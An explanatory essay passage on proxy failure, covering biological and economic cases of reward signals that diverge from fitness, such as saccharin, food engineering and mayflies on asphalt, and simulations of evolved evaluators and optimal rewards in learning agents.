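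The simplest version of this model, in which cocaine always produces a positive error, is wrong. It predicts that rats will keep learning about any new signal that accompanies a dose they already expect, but Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found in 2007 that such learning was blocked, as it is with food. Direct action on dopamine also doesn't guarantee that an animal will choose a drug when a natural reward is available. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) reports that 94% of rats preferred saccharin-sweetened water to intravenous cocaine, and that rats also preferred sugar to cocaine.

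### How selecting on a proxy can spoil it

In the saccharin experiments, a researcher separated sweetness from calories, but John and colleagues argue that selection itself can make a proxy diverge from its objective. Their first example is Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a bounty for each rat's tail. Rats without tails soon appeared, perhaps because people had let them go to breed, and some residents started farming rats.

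In their terms, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. The government was the regulator and the rat catchers were the agents. In the brain, the agents are competing representations of foods and actions, which dopamine helps strengthen or weaken. A regulator needs a proxy because it can't observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence, and it has to rank its options on a single scale.

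In a complicated world, there are many ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal, and these often take fewer resources. Agents that find them get ahead and become more common, which makes the proxy a worse guide than it was before anyone used it. The agents don't need to intend this, because random variation and selection can produce the same result.

John and colleagues describe this as a pressure that other forces can counteract. A proxy may stay reliable if it and the goal have nearly the same causes. Selection can also act on the regulator, since a firm that pays its staff for useless work may go bankrupt and an animal that is easily fooled about food may die young. The general claim that more complicated systems are more prone to this kind of failure still lacks a rigorous test.

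The journal published twenty commentaries with the article, and several questioned what counts as failure. The biologist Peter Nonacs discussed peahens that prefer males with large, bright tails, even if such tails make the males less healthy. He argued that this proxy works because a peahen's real goal is to have many grandchildren, and sons with impressive tails will attract more mates. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu made a similar point about addiction, which is a failure for the person but a success for the dopamine system.

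John and colleagues reply that failure always depends on which goal an observer assigns to which part of the system. They imagine peafowl on another island, where large tails never spread and the birds would waste less energy and have higher average fitness. But average fitness is a measure of the population, while each peahen's choice affects her own descendants. If the goal is an individual's fitness, Nonacs has the better argument about the peahen.

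The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that addictions and ordinary preferences come from the same reward system, so a misleading dopamine signal doesn't explain what sets addiction apart. He would distinguish them by timing, because an addict's preference for the drug is temporary and conflicts with what the same person wants at other times. This fits many addicts' experience, but it judges the failure by the person's own lasting goals rather than by fitness.

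In another commentary, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) suggest a defence. They point out that the brain has separate circuits for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating. Each goal is a proxy for fitness, and together they approximate it better than any one of them pursued to excess. A thirsty rat, for example, eventually leaves the sugar and looks for water. John and colleagues reply that if an animal's choices are consistent, its many proxies amount to one combined score, which can also fail. But they accept that variety reduces the risk and that real animals needn't be consistent.

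### Food made to please

The reply also separates *closed* failure, in which selection on the proxy makes the proxy worse, from *open* failure, in which the proxy is poor for some outside reason. A rat drinking from a bottle of saccharin is an example of open failure, because its drinking doesn't change what is in the bottle.

Commercial food is closer to closed failure. A company tries many recipes and keeps those that sell, and sales depend partly on how much people enjoy the taste. The recipes are the agents, and the eaters' reward systems help to select among them. Over time, shops fill with foods that please people, whether or not they nourish them, and taste becomes a less reliable guide to nutrition. In another commentary, the economist Pier Luigi Sacco argued that the dopamine system evolved where resources were limited, so it is poorly suited to a market in products that stimulate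 it strongly.

John and colleagues treat diet drinks differently. Someone who chooses aspartame to avoid calories is deliberately using the receptor's error, because they want the sweet taste without the energy it usually indicates.

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when maximising a proxy does harm. The paper starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the true objective depends on many features and the proxy on only some of them. Neth's numerical example uses happiness and beauty, but it works equally well for food. Let x be a recipe's sweetness and y its other nutritional qualities, and let its true value be x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that:

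2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Suppose a recipe starts with 3 each of sweetness (x) and everything else (y), for a value of 6. The company, which cares only about sweetness, can raise x to about 3.58 without reducing y, and the value improves to 6.58. Beyond that point, raising x reduces y. At x = 4, y has fallen to 2 and the value is back to 6. At the maximum sweetness of about 4.25, y is zero and the value is also about 4.25.

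Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising a proxy completely pushes every feature it omits to its lowest possible level, provided that more of any feature uses more resources. The result can still be an improvement. A recipe that starts with 2 of each has a value of 4, and the sweetest recipe is worth 4.25. Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, which guarantees that maximising the proxy will make things worse. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. The recipe that starts with 3 of each meets this condition, unlike the one that starts with 2 of each. Similarly, seeking out the sweetest food could be good for an ancestor who was short of energy but bad for a well-fed descendant.

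These results describe the long run and don't establish how soon the harm begins. Neth thinks the most plausible remedy is to stop maximising when the true value starts to fall, which requires some way of detecting the fall. Nausea and fullness can stop a meal within minutes or hours. Tooth decay and diabetes take much longer to appear, and by then the eater has had thousands of meals that could have contributed.

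Taste is also only part of why people overeat modern food. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research clinic for four weeks, with two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on minimally processed food. The meals offered had matching amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and the volunteers could eat as much as they wanted. On the ultra-processed diet, they ate about 500 more calories a day and gained 0.9 kg. On the minimally processed diet, they lost 0.9 kg. Yet they rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. They ate the ultra-processed food faster, which may have left less time for gut signals to stop them.

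### Mayflies on asphalt

A proxy can fail just as badly when nobody exploits it. Mayflies grow up in water, and the winged adults live for only a few hours or days, without eating. A female has to find water quickly to lay her eggs, so she looks for horizontally polarised light, which vibrates mostly from side to side. Water reflects such light, and for most of the insects' history few other large surfaces did.

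In 1998, György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that mayflies were mating above dry asphalt roads and laying their eggs on them. In tests, the insects gathered at shiny black plastic but not at white plastic or aluminium foil, which don't polarise light in the same way. Dark, smooth asphalt can polarise light more strongly than a stream does, so a female may prefer the road even when water is nearby, and the eggs she lays there dry out.

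Nobody designed the roads to attract mayflies, and the asphalt doesn't change in response to their choices, so this is open failure. A mayfly with a stronger preference for polarised light would be even more likely to choose the road. Relying more heavily on the proxy would therefore not help here, though John and colleagues suggest in their reply that it may help in cases of open failure.

A rat that drinks saccharin later gets signals from its gut and can choose differently the next day. A female mayfly usually dies soon after laying and gets no signal of whether her eggs hatched. Natural selection could eventually favour females that use additional cues, if the population lasts long enough. People can act sooner by changing the surfaces that mayflies mistake for water. Solar panels attract mayflies because they polarize reflected light as water does, and Horváth and colleagues found in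 2010 that dividing the panels with white lines made them at least ten times less attractive.

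## Simulated animals that inherit their measure of success

In a computer simulation, researchers can measure both how highly an animal rates something and how that rating affects its number of descendants. A biologist can count the eggs that a mayfly lays on a road, but can't measure how highly the insect rates asphalt or work out how many descendants it loses as a result. The programmer of a simulation writes the rules for births and deaths, so the fitness of each simulated animal, or agent, follows from those rules. The agent's internal evaluator is a set of numbers in its genome. Researchers can let evaluators evolve and then compare them with fitness.

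### When the experimenter does the judging

An influential early simulation did not include an evaluator. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) wanted to show that learning can speed up evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Each of their organisms has 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of setting them is useful. An organism with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so natural selection cannot favor any organism over another until the whole combination appears by chance. Simulated populations without learning never solved the problem.

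Hinton and Nowlan then allowed genes to leave some connections open. An organism tries up to 1,000 random settings for its open connections during its life. If it has ten correct connections and ten open ones, each try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so it has about a 62% chance of succeeding before it dies. With five open, it needs about 32 tries on average. Organisms that succeed earlier leave more offspring, so every extra correct gene now helps. Over generations, correct settings replace many of the open ones, and organisms are born with much of what their ancestors had to learn. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist who asked how organisms secure adaptive changes.

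Hinton and Nowlan concluded that one learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing and testing a new organism. But a trial is useful only because the organism stops when it reaches the right combination, and nothing in its genome identifies that combination. As Batali and Grundy point out, the experimenter decided when learning had succeeded. The model shows how valuable a perfect evaluator would be without explaining how a lineage could acquire one.

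### One network acts and another keeps score

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) encodes the evaluator in each agent's genome. The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores that hunt them, trees to hide in and walls that hurt them if they collide. An agent sees a few cells in each of four directions and senses its own energy and health. It moves one cell at a time. It dies if it starves or takes too much damage, and it reproduces once it has enough energy. Its offspring receive a copy of its genome with a few mutations, sometimes mixed with a neighbour's genome.

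Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* describes in detail how these agents learn. Each has two small neural networks, which are programs that turn inputs into outputs through adjustable numbers called weights. The action network selects one of the four moves based on what the agent senses. The evaluation network uses the same information to score how good the situation is. The genome fixes the evaluation network for life but sets only the starting weights of the action network.

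At each step, the agent scores its situation and compares the result with the previous score:

learning signal = score now − score one step earlier

The learning rule makes the last move more likely in that kind of situation if the signal is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The adjusted action network then selects the next move.

Suppose a plant is three cells east of an agent. In a recent reconstruction of this world, the input for a plant is 0.67 at three cells and 0.83 at two. If the evaluation network's inherited weight for this input is 2, a step east raises the score from 1.33 to 1.67, and the agent learns to approach plants. If the weight is −2, the same step lowers the score, and the agent learns equally well to walk away from food. Nothing corrects the second agent's evaluator during its life, but the agent will probably starve before it reproduces. Natural selection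 is the only feedback on the evaluator, because Ackley and Littman gave their agents no other measure of success.

### Which populations lasted longest

Ackley and Littman compared the full system with four others. In the first, agents evolved but didn't learn, and in the second, they learned but didn't evolve. In the third, they kept the random networks they started with, and in the fourth, they ignored their senses and moved at random. Ackley and Littman ran 100 populations of each system until each died out or reached a million time steps.

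Agents that both learned and evolved did best, but Mitchell reports that learning alone was almost as good. Evolution alone was little better than fixed random networks, and both did much worse than random movement. About 60% of the populations that only evolved were extinct by step 1,500.

Ackley and Littman suggested that a good evaluator is easier to produce by chance than good behaviour. A simplified count of the weights makes this plausible. The evaluation network needs four positive weights to favour plants in all four directions, and random signs provide them one time in 16. The action network has two outputs, which together code for the move. The agent walks towards plants if each of the four inputs pushes both outputs the right way, which requires eight correct signs and happens by chance one time in 256. An agent that starts with the four correct signs in its evaluation network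 can learn the eight in its action network.

The original study reported no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each system, stopping each trial at 2,000 steps. In the averages below, a population still alive at the end is counted as lasting 2,000 steps.

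| System | Mean survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution alone again did worse than random movement, but fixed random networks now did better. Learning added 109 steps to the survival of fixed networks, and evolution added another 61. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, agents that learned and evolved survived 202 steps longer. An agent's survival therefore depends a good deal on how it represents its behaviour, as well as on its evaluator. Because 2,000 steps is a short time for evolution, these trials mainly test evaluators that arose by chance.

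### Once the skill is inborn

Ackley and Littman followed one unusually successful population for millions of steps to see what happens to an evaluator over a longer time. They used a method from biology that compares how quickly different genes change. Mutation affects all genes equally, so if a gene changes slowly, selection must be removing most of its mutations. They compared genes for acting on food, genes for evaluating food and genes with no function.

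During the first 600,000 steps, the evaluation genes changed most slowly. Newborn agents had to learn to approach plants, and they could do so only if their evaluators rated being near food as good. Later, the action genes changed most slowly and the evaluation genes varied more. By then, agents were born with a tendency to approach food and had less need to learn it.

Selection favours inborn skill because learning has disadvantages. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Learning and Evolution*, note that a learner behaves badly until it has learned, and may learn the wrong thing if it misses a crucial experience. But as inborn skill improves, an agent loses less if a mutation damages its evaluator.

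A standard result from population genetics shows how this can ruin an evaluator. Suppose that a mutation breaks the evaluator in a fraction *u* of births, and that an agent with a broken evaluator leaves fewer offspring by a fraction *s*. In a large population that reproduces by copying, mutation and selection balance when:

share of agents with a broken evaluator = u / s

Suppose the mutation rate *u* is one in 1,000. If agents with a broken evaluator have 10% fewer offspring, they will make up only 1% of the population. If inborn skill reduces this loss to 1%, their share rises to 10%, and at a loss of 0.2% it reaches half. Once the loss is no greater than the mutation rate, working evaluators eventually disappear unless new mutations repair them.

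Ackley and Littman called this effect *shielding*, because well-adapted inborn behaviour had apparently protected a badly adapted evaluator from selection. They thought it contributed to the population's eventual extinction. Such an evaluator is still dangerous because these agents never stop learning, and an agent born with the right habits may learn to abandon them.

The evidence for shielding is suggestive, but it comes from a single population. Over the whole run, the evaluation genes changed more slowly than the genes without a function, so selection still preserved them to some extent. The trials in the 2026 reconstruction were over a thousand times too short to test the effect.

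### Evaluators without an energy gauge

The inputs to Ackley and Littman's evaluation network included the agent's energy and health, which largely determined whether the agent would reproduce or die. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether an evaluator could evolve without such helpful inputs. They built three abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. The agent sees only the number of the current state, written as four binary digits. Every state has a true fitness value, usually −1, 0 or +1, but the agent never receives it. The average value of the states the agent visits over its lifetime affects only how many offspring it leaves.

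In the *count-flip* world, each action flips one of the four digits, and fitness depends on how many of them are 1. In *mod-inc*, the actions add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, and fitness depends on the remainder after dividing that number by three. *Small-world* combines simple rules for moving and for fitness, but their cycles are out of step. Batali and Grundy evolved populations of 60 agents in each world for at least 200 generations and repeated each simulation ten times.

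Their first learning design resembled Ackley and Littman's, with one network for acting and another for evaluating. They measured an evaluator's accuracy by the correlation between its scores and the true fitness of the states, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation levelled off near 0.25 in count-flip, and reached about 0.4 in mod-inc and just over 0.7 in small-world.

Learning clearly helped only in small-world, where average fitness after 200 generations was 0.58, compared with 0.44 for similar agents that couldn't learn. In count-flip, average fitness was slightly lower with learning (0.60) than without it (0.69). Batali and Grundy explain that learning splits the problem in two. Evolution has to produce an evaluator that recognises good states, and the agent has to learn which actions lead to them. These two tasks are easier than evolving the right action for every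 state in small-world, but not in the other worlds.

### A useful mistake in state 12

One evolved agent from small-world illustrates how an inaccurate evaluator can improve behaviour. The rule for moving in this world is:

next state = state + 1 + remainder of (state + action) ÷ 3

After 15, the numbers start again at 0. A state has a fitness of +1 if its number divides evenly by four, −1 if the remainder is 1, and 0 otherwise. From state 12, the agent has these choices:

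| Action | Next state | True fitness | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |

At birth, the agent usually chooses action 0 and loses a point. The learning rule counts any score above 0.5 as a success, so it strengthens action 1 and weakens the other three. The agent learns to move to state 14, one of the two best options.

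The evaluator is wrong about state 14, which is no better than state 15, but the mistake helps. This learner can register only success or failure, and no action from state 12 leads to anything better than a neutral outcome. If the evaluator had given harmful states 0, neutral states 0.5 and good states 1, none of the four actions would have counted as a success, and the rule would have discouraged whichever one the agent tried.

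A similar mistake hurts the agent in state 7, where it can reach state 8, worth +1, or state 10, worth 0. The evaluator gives both states the top score, and the agent settles on state 10. The mistakes have a limited effect overall. If the agent visits each of the 16 states once and makes its most likely choice, it earns 1 point in total at birth and 10 after learning, out of a possible 12. The correlation between its evaluator's scores and true fitness is about 0.71.

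In another design in the same study, agents learned to predict which state each action would lead to, then chose the action whose predicted state got the best score. Over the generations, their predictions became slightly less accurate while their behaviour improved. One agent in small-world almost always predicted a state numbered 8 or higher, so it treated states 4 and 12, for example, as the same. This did no harm, because states eight apart have the same fitness in that world, and it left the evaluator with fewer states to score.

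Batali and Grundy trace these distortions to the early generations, when the evaluators were so poor that accurate predictions were useless. Selection favoured predictions whose errors happened to suit the evaluator, and later evaluators adapted to those errors. The two networks worked well together, although neither represented the world accurately.

The study also partly tests shielding, the idea that inborn skill weakens selection on the evaluator. In some simulations, newborns started with random weights in the network that learned, so they couldn't inherit skilled behaviour. In a design where agents learned to predict the evaluator's score for each action, the evaluators then became more accurate than when agents could inherit those weights, which fits the idea. In the design closest to Ackley and Littman's, however, the evaluators were about as accurate either way.

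### How reliable does the evaluator need to be?

In 1991, Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller simulated simple creatures that had to tell food from poison. Smell gave an inborn but imperfect clue. Colour was reliable throughout a creature's life, but the colour that meant food varied from one creature to another, so each had to learn it. A creature could learn which colour usually went with the smell of food, so smell served as the evaluator.

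Learning took longest to evolve when smell was either nearly useless or nearly perfect. Creatures can't learn anything about colour from a useless sense of smell, and they don't need to know about colour if their sense of smell is perfect. An inherited evaluator is therefore most useful for learning when it is right fairly often but still leaves something to learn.

In 1993, Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi gave their agents a more specific signal than a score like Ackley and Littman's, which indicates only whether things have improved. Each agent had extra output nodes that produced a target for what its action should have been, and it adjusted its behaviour towards that target. As in the other simulations, learned behaviour gradually became inborn. The evolved targets were useful but hard to predict, so an observer couldn't simply read them as a description of good behaviour.

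An agent can also benefit from learning something that is not directly connected to fitness. Nolfi and Floreano describe a simulation in which selection favoured agents that found food, while during life each agent learned to predict what it would sense after its next move. The agent needed no evaluator because it could compare each prediction with what it sensed next. Learning to predict also made the agents better at finding food, because selection had favoured starting networks in which it had that effect.

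### Rewards shaped by births and deaths

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated populations in which the reward itself could evolve. Their agents moved around a walled area and had to eat roughly once every 500 to 1,000 steps to maintain their energy. Agents with more energy were less likely to die and more likely to reproduce, and older agents were more likely to die. The researchers didn't rank the agents or select the best ones, so a reward could spread only through the births and deaths of the agents that had it.

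Each agent inherits two weights, with some mutation, and keeps them for life. They determine its reward at each step:

reward = food weight × food eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × effort

Either weight can be positive or negative. The movement reward is multiplied by 0.01 because an agent can collect it at every step but eats only occasionally. If an agent makes one unit of effort per step and eats once every 500 steps, a movement weight of 0.2 brings as much reward between meals as a food weight of 1 brings from each meal.

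The researchers expected food to become rewarding and effort to become slightly unpleasant, as tiredness is for animals. Starting from random weights, populations evolved a positive reward for food. The weights for movement fell into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. A positive weight is surprising because movement uses energy, and agents rewarded for it could become too active to forage efficiently. It may survive because active agents encounter more food, particularly before they have learned to search well. The movement reward was smaller when food was scarcer or when the researchers occasionally moved the food.

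Selection shaped the rewards only where they affected survival. When food was very plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because agents with poor rewards also got enough to eat. In other simulations, Kanagawa and Doya added food with a fifth of the normal energy, or poisonous food that reduced an agent's energy. The reward for normal food remained stable, but the rewards for these less important foods tended not to. Selection on parts of the evaluator was thus weak even in agents that still had to learn.

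*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes evolution and learning as two linked loops, in which evolution adjusts a network's starting state so that it can learn well. This starting state corresponds to the inherited action weights in Ackley and Littman's agents. Even with a better starting state, a network still needs a learning signal from an evaluator or from the environment.

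### What simulated animals get for free

The biggest simplification in several of these models is that the agent's inputs already track its fitness closely. In the reconstruction of Ackley and Littman's world, an agent needs 60 of a possible 100 units of energy to reproduce and dies when its energy or health reaches zero. An evaluator that gives high scores to high energy and good health will therefore be right most of the time. Animals have hunger and pain, but these depend on sensors that had to evolve and can be wrong. For example, the gut sensor responds to some sugars the body can't burn.

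The reward of Kanagawa and Doya's agents counts the food they eat, so they don't need to infer energy from a cue like sweetness. They can also sense the difference between normal food and poor or poisonous food, so nothing in their world resembles saccharin. The researchers chose which two things the reward could depend on, and selection only had to find suitable weights for them. In animals, selection also had to produce the senses.

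Batali and Grundy removed the energy gauge, but the value of an action still depends only on the next state, which makes credit assignment much easier than it is for animals. Their worlds also contain no chance events, and the agent sees the complete state at every step. They proposed studying worlds with randomness and hidden information next.

None of these evaluators has to make an agent want to reproduce. In Ackley and Littman's world, an agent's only actions are moves, and it reproduces automatically when it has enough energy. Kanagawa and Doya's agents also reproduce automatically, and each newborn receives 40% of its parent's energy. Real animals may have to find a mate and care for their young, and an animal with no inclination to do either might leave no descendants even if it ate well.

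## Why the best reward for a limited learner is not fitness itself

A learning system works to increase a number called its *reward*. Selection in the simulated worlds produced rewards for food and sometimes for movement, though neither is the same as leaving descendants. Even if an animal could immediately sense every addition to its fitness as reward, in many cases it would leave fewer descendants than an animal with a different reward. This is because a reward has to both define success and guide an animal that doesn't yet know how to succeed, and fitness is often a poor guide.

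### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) turned the design question into a definition in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Their *optimal reward* is:

r\*ₐ = arg max 𝔼[F(h)], where rₐ ∈ Rₐ, E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(rₐ), E⟩

A is the learner, including its senses, memory and learning rule. Rₐ is the set of rewards this learner could have, and rₐ is one of them. A(rₐ) is the learner with that reward. E is an environment, and P gives the probability that the learner will live in each one. The learner's life in an environment produces a history, h, of everything it senses and does. The symbol ∼ means that chance helps determine which environment or history occurs. F(h) is the fitness of that history, such as the number of offspring. 𝔼 is the average over environments and histories, and "arg max" means the reward that makes this average highest.

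The learner tries to collect as much of the reward rₐ as it can. It never receives its fitness F(h), which is calculated only for the finished life. One candidate in the search gives the learner a reward equal to each addition to fitness as it happens. The optimal reward can't do worse than this fitness reward, because the search includes it. Experiments are needed to find out whether another reward does better, and by how much.

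In the first experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions vary from one life to the next. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness. Water adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards. Each reward gave a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and each life lasted 75,000 steps.

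Many of these rewards led to more meals than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all the rewards that beat it penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent did not eat often enough.

The agent could have learned that water is useful without a penalty for thirst. Its learning rule resembles the prediction-error rule for dopamine, except that an action also gets credit for leading to a state from which the agent expects more reward. The value of a meal therefore spreads back to the step before it and eventually to the drink many steps earlier, whereas the penalty makes drinking worthwhile from the start.

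Suppose a meal takes six correct moves in a row, with four options at each move, and a wrong move sends the animal back to the beginning. If only the meal brings a reward, the animal has to complete the whole sequence by chance, which happens on average once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts. If each correct move also brings a small reward, the animal can learn the moves one at a time, in about four attempts each, or 24 in total. In a life of 500 attempts, an animal rewarded only for meals has about an 11% chance of ever eating. In a life of five million attempts, it would spend less than 0.1% of its time finding the sequence, so the extra rewards would hardly matter.

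The second experiment hides the food in two boxes. The agent has to open a closed box and eat at the very next step, before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life, so during that time the agent can't learn where to find food from a reward for eating. The best of 54,000 rewards penalized a hungry agent slightly less for opening a box (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). The agent therefore kept opening empty boxes and already knew how to reach the boxes when food appeared, while the agent with the best fitness reward still had to learn.

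The agent with the best reward also ended up running back and forth between the boxes, while the agent with the best fitness reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. That wait takes ten steps on average, longer than the average walk to the other box. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents ate less.

The choice of zero point also affected performance. A fitness reward that made hunger slightly negative worked better than one that made it zero, even though subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most in the long run. The agent starts out expecting roughly zero reward from any action, so when familiar actions earn slightly less than that, it tries the others.

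### When the learner's model is wrong

Giving an agent a longer life doesn't always make fitness a good reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a small world of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The agent can't see a worm until reaching it. It plans its route using a model built from experience, but the model uses only what the agent senses now, not which corridors it has just checked.

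The researchers searched for the best reward of this form:

reward = w₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took two steps ago scores 0.5, and one it took 100 steps ago scores 0.99. The second term therefore rewards the agent for doing something it hasn't done lately.

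| Reward | w₁ | w₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so the agent got stuck, although the next worm was always somewhere else. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating, which kept the agent searching even though its model was just as wrong.

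In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the agent see the worm but varied how many moves ahead it could plan. An agent that plans no moves ahead acts at random whatever its reward. An agent that plans eight moves ahead can always find a route to the worm, so no reward can improve on a reward for eating. At depths in between, adding the novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two moves further ahead. A different reward therefore stops helping when the learner is good enough, and also when it is too limited to use any reward.

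In another of their worlds, the direct route to food ran through a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two positions apart. With a reward only for eating, it kept going in and coming out on the same side, and ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. With the best reward, which penalised it for entering places where its predictions had often been wrong, the agent took the long way round and ate about 90, almost as many as the best possible agent that avoided the room. In a second world, where a fan blew the agent back from the direct route, it ate about 78 worms per 1,000 steps with the same reward, compared with 34 with a reward based only on eating.

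The agent in the corridors needs a reward that permanently changes what it does, because the plan it derives from its model for getting food is a bad one. *Shaping rewards*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. They act as hints rather than a different goal, so they would help an agent that is merely slow to learn, but not the one in the corridors.

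The experiments make finding a good reward look easier than it would be for natural selection. The researchers included novelty and prediction errors because they expected these to help, and they tested thousands of combinations. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that trying every reward this way isn't practical for larger problems.

### What ancestors can supply

Economists reached a similar conclusion. They usually take people's preferences as given, but in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) asks why an animal would have preferences at all, instead of fixed responses. He answers that animals meet situations too new for selection to have produced the right response. He compares nature to a firm's owner who delegates decisions to a manager, the individual animal. The animal can find out where food is this week, and its inherited *utilities*, the values it places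 on outcomes, reflect what food did for its ancestors' reproduction.

Utilities also take less information to specify than a separate response to each choice. An animal that might have to choose between any two of 100 foods would need 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950, separate instructions, but only 100 utilities. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson shows that an animal with the right utilities can adapt to unknown odds with a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that works best whatever the odds must amount to using those same utilities.

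Robson attaches utility to food and other means of reproducing, because an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An animal tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more offspring, or picks at random if they tie. It commits to the worse option one time in three. An animal with an inherited preference for A never makes this mistake and averages 1.67 offspring from its final choice instead of 1.56.

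Robson also draws an analogy with chess, where only winning matters. A program that can't search to the end of the game needs scores for the pieces and positions it can reach. Analysing many complete games can supply those scores, much as selection over many lives can supply utilities. A program that could search every game to the end would need only a value for winning. For the same reason, Sorg's agents needed only a reward for eating once they could plan eight moves ahead.

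### Nuts, leaves and mistaken beliefs

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006) consider a creature that already cares about offspring and has some idea of how to get them. They show that it does best to value only offspring if it fully understands how the world works. If its understanding is incomplete, it can do better by also valuing things like food.

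Suppose a creature has to choose between nuts and leaves, and cares only about raising a surviving offspring. Nuts will help it through the coming winter, but it doesn't account for this, so it underestimates its chance of success with nuts by 0.2. One day its true chance is 0.6 if it eats nuts and 0.5 if it eats leaves. It believes the chances are 0.4 and 0.5, so it chooses leaves, which lowers its expected number of surviving offspring by 0.1.

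A second creature has the same mistaken beliefs but also enjoys nuts, and this pleasure is worth 0.2 on a scale where an offspring is worth 1. It values the nuts at 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and correctly chooses them. The next day, a predator near the nut tree lowers the true chance of an offspring from choosing nuts to 0.3. The creature believes the chance is 0.1, so it values the nuts at 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and correctly chooses leaves. If the pleasure had been worth 0.5, it would have chosen the nuts.

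A creature with accurate beliefs would do best with zero pleasure. For example, if the true chance with nuts were 0.4, an accurate creature that added 0.2 for pleasure would wrongly choose nuts over leaves.

Samuelson and Swinkels call the pleasure *y*, the creature's estimate of the advantage of nuts *δ*, and their true advantage *Δ*. The creature eats the nuts if y + δ is greater than zero, and the best value of y satisfies:

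𝔼[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The left-hand side is the average true advantage of nuts when the creature is exactly undecided. If nuts are better on average in those cases, getting more pleasure from nuts would improve its choices, and if leaves are better, getting less would. In the example, Δ is always δ + 0.2, so the best y is 0.2.

Only close decisions determine how strong a desire should be. Suppose the true advantage of nuts averages 0.1 + 0.5δ, where δ is the creature's estimate. If its usual estimate is 0.6, the true advantage is then only 0.4, so the creature usually overrates nuts. It still needs some pleasure in them. When it estimates the advantage at −0.1, the true advantage is +0.05, and without that pleasure it would wrongly refuse them. The best amount of pleasure is 0.2, because the true advantage is zero when the estimate is −0.2. An observer therefore can't work out the right strength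 of a desire from the creature's average error.

The less informative an organism's beliefs are, the stronger its desire should be. People can stop themselves from blinking for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because they seldom have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea.

The same reasoning may explain temptation. A hunter may have fairly good information about the dangers of a trip but poor information about whether it is safe to skip a meal, since a famine could follow years of plenty. The best desire for a steak might then be 0.1 when the hunter still has to catch it and 0.3 when it is already on the table. If the pleasure of eating steak has to be the same in both cases, a pleasure of 0.1 and a discomfort of 0.2 at leaving visible food uneaten would produce the right choices. Such a person would be happier with cashews in the cupboard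 than in a bowl within reach, even if they managed not to eat any.

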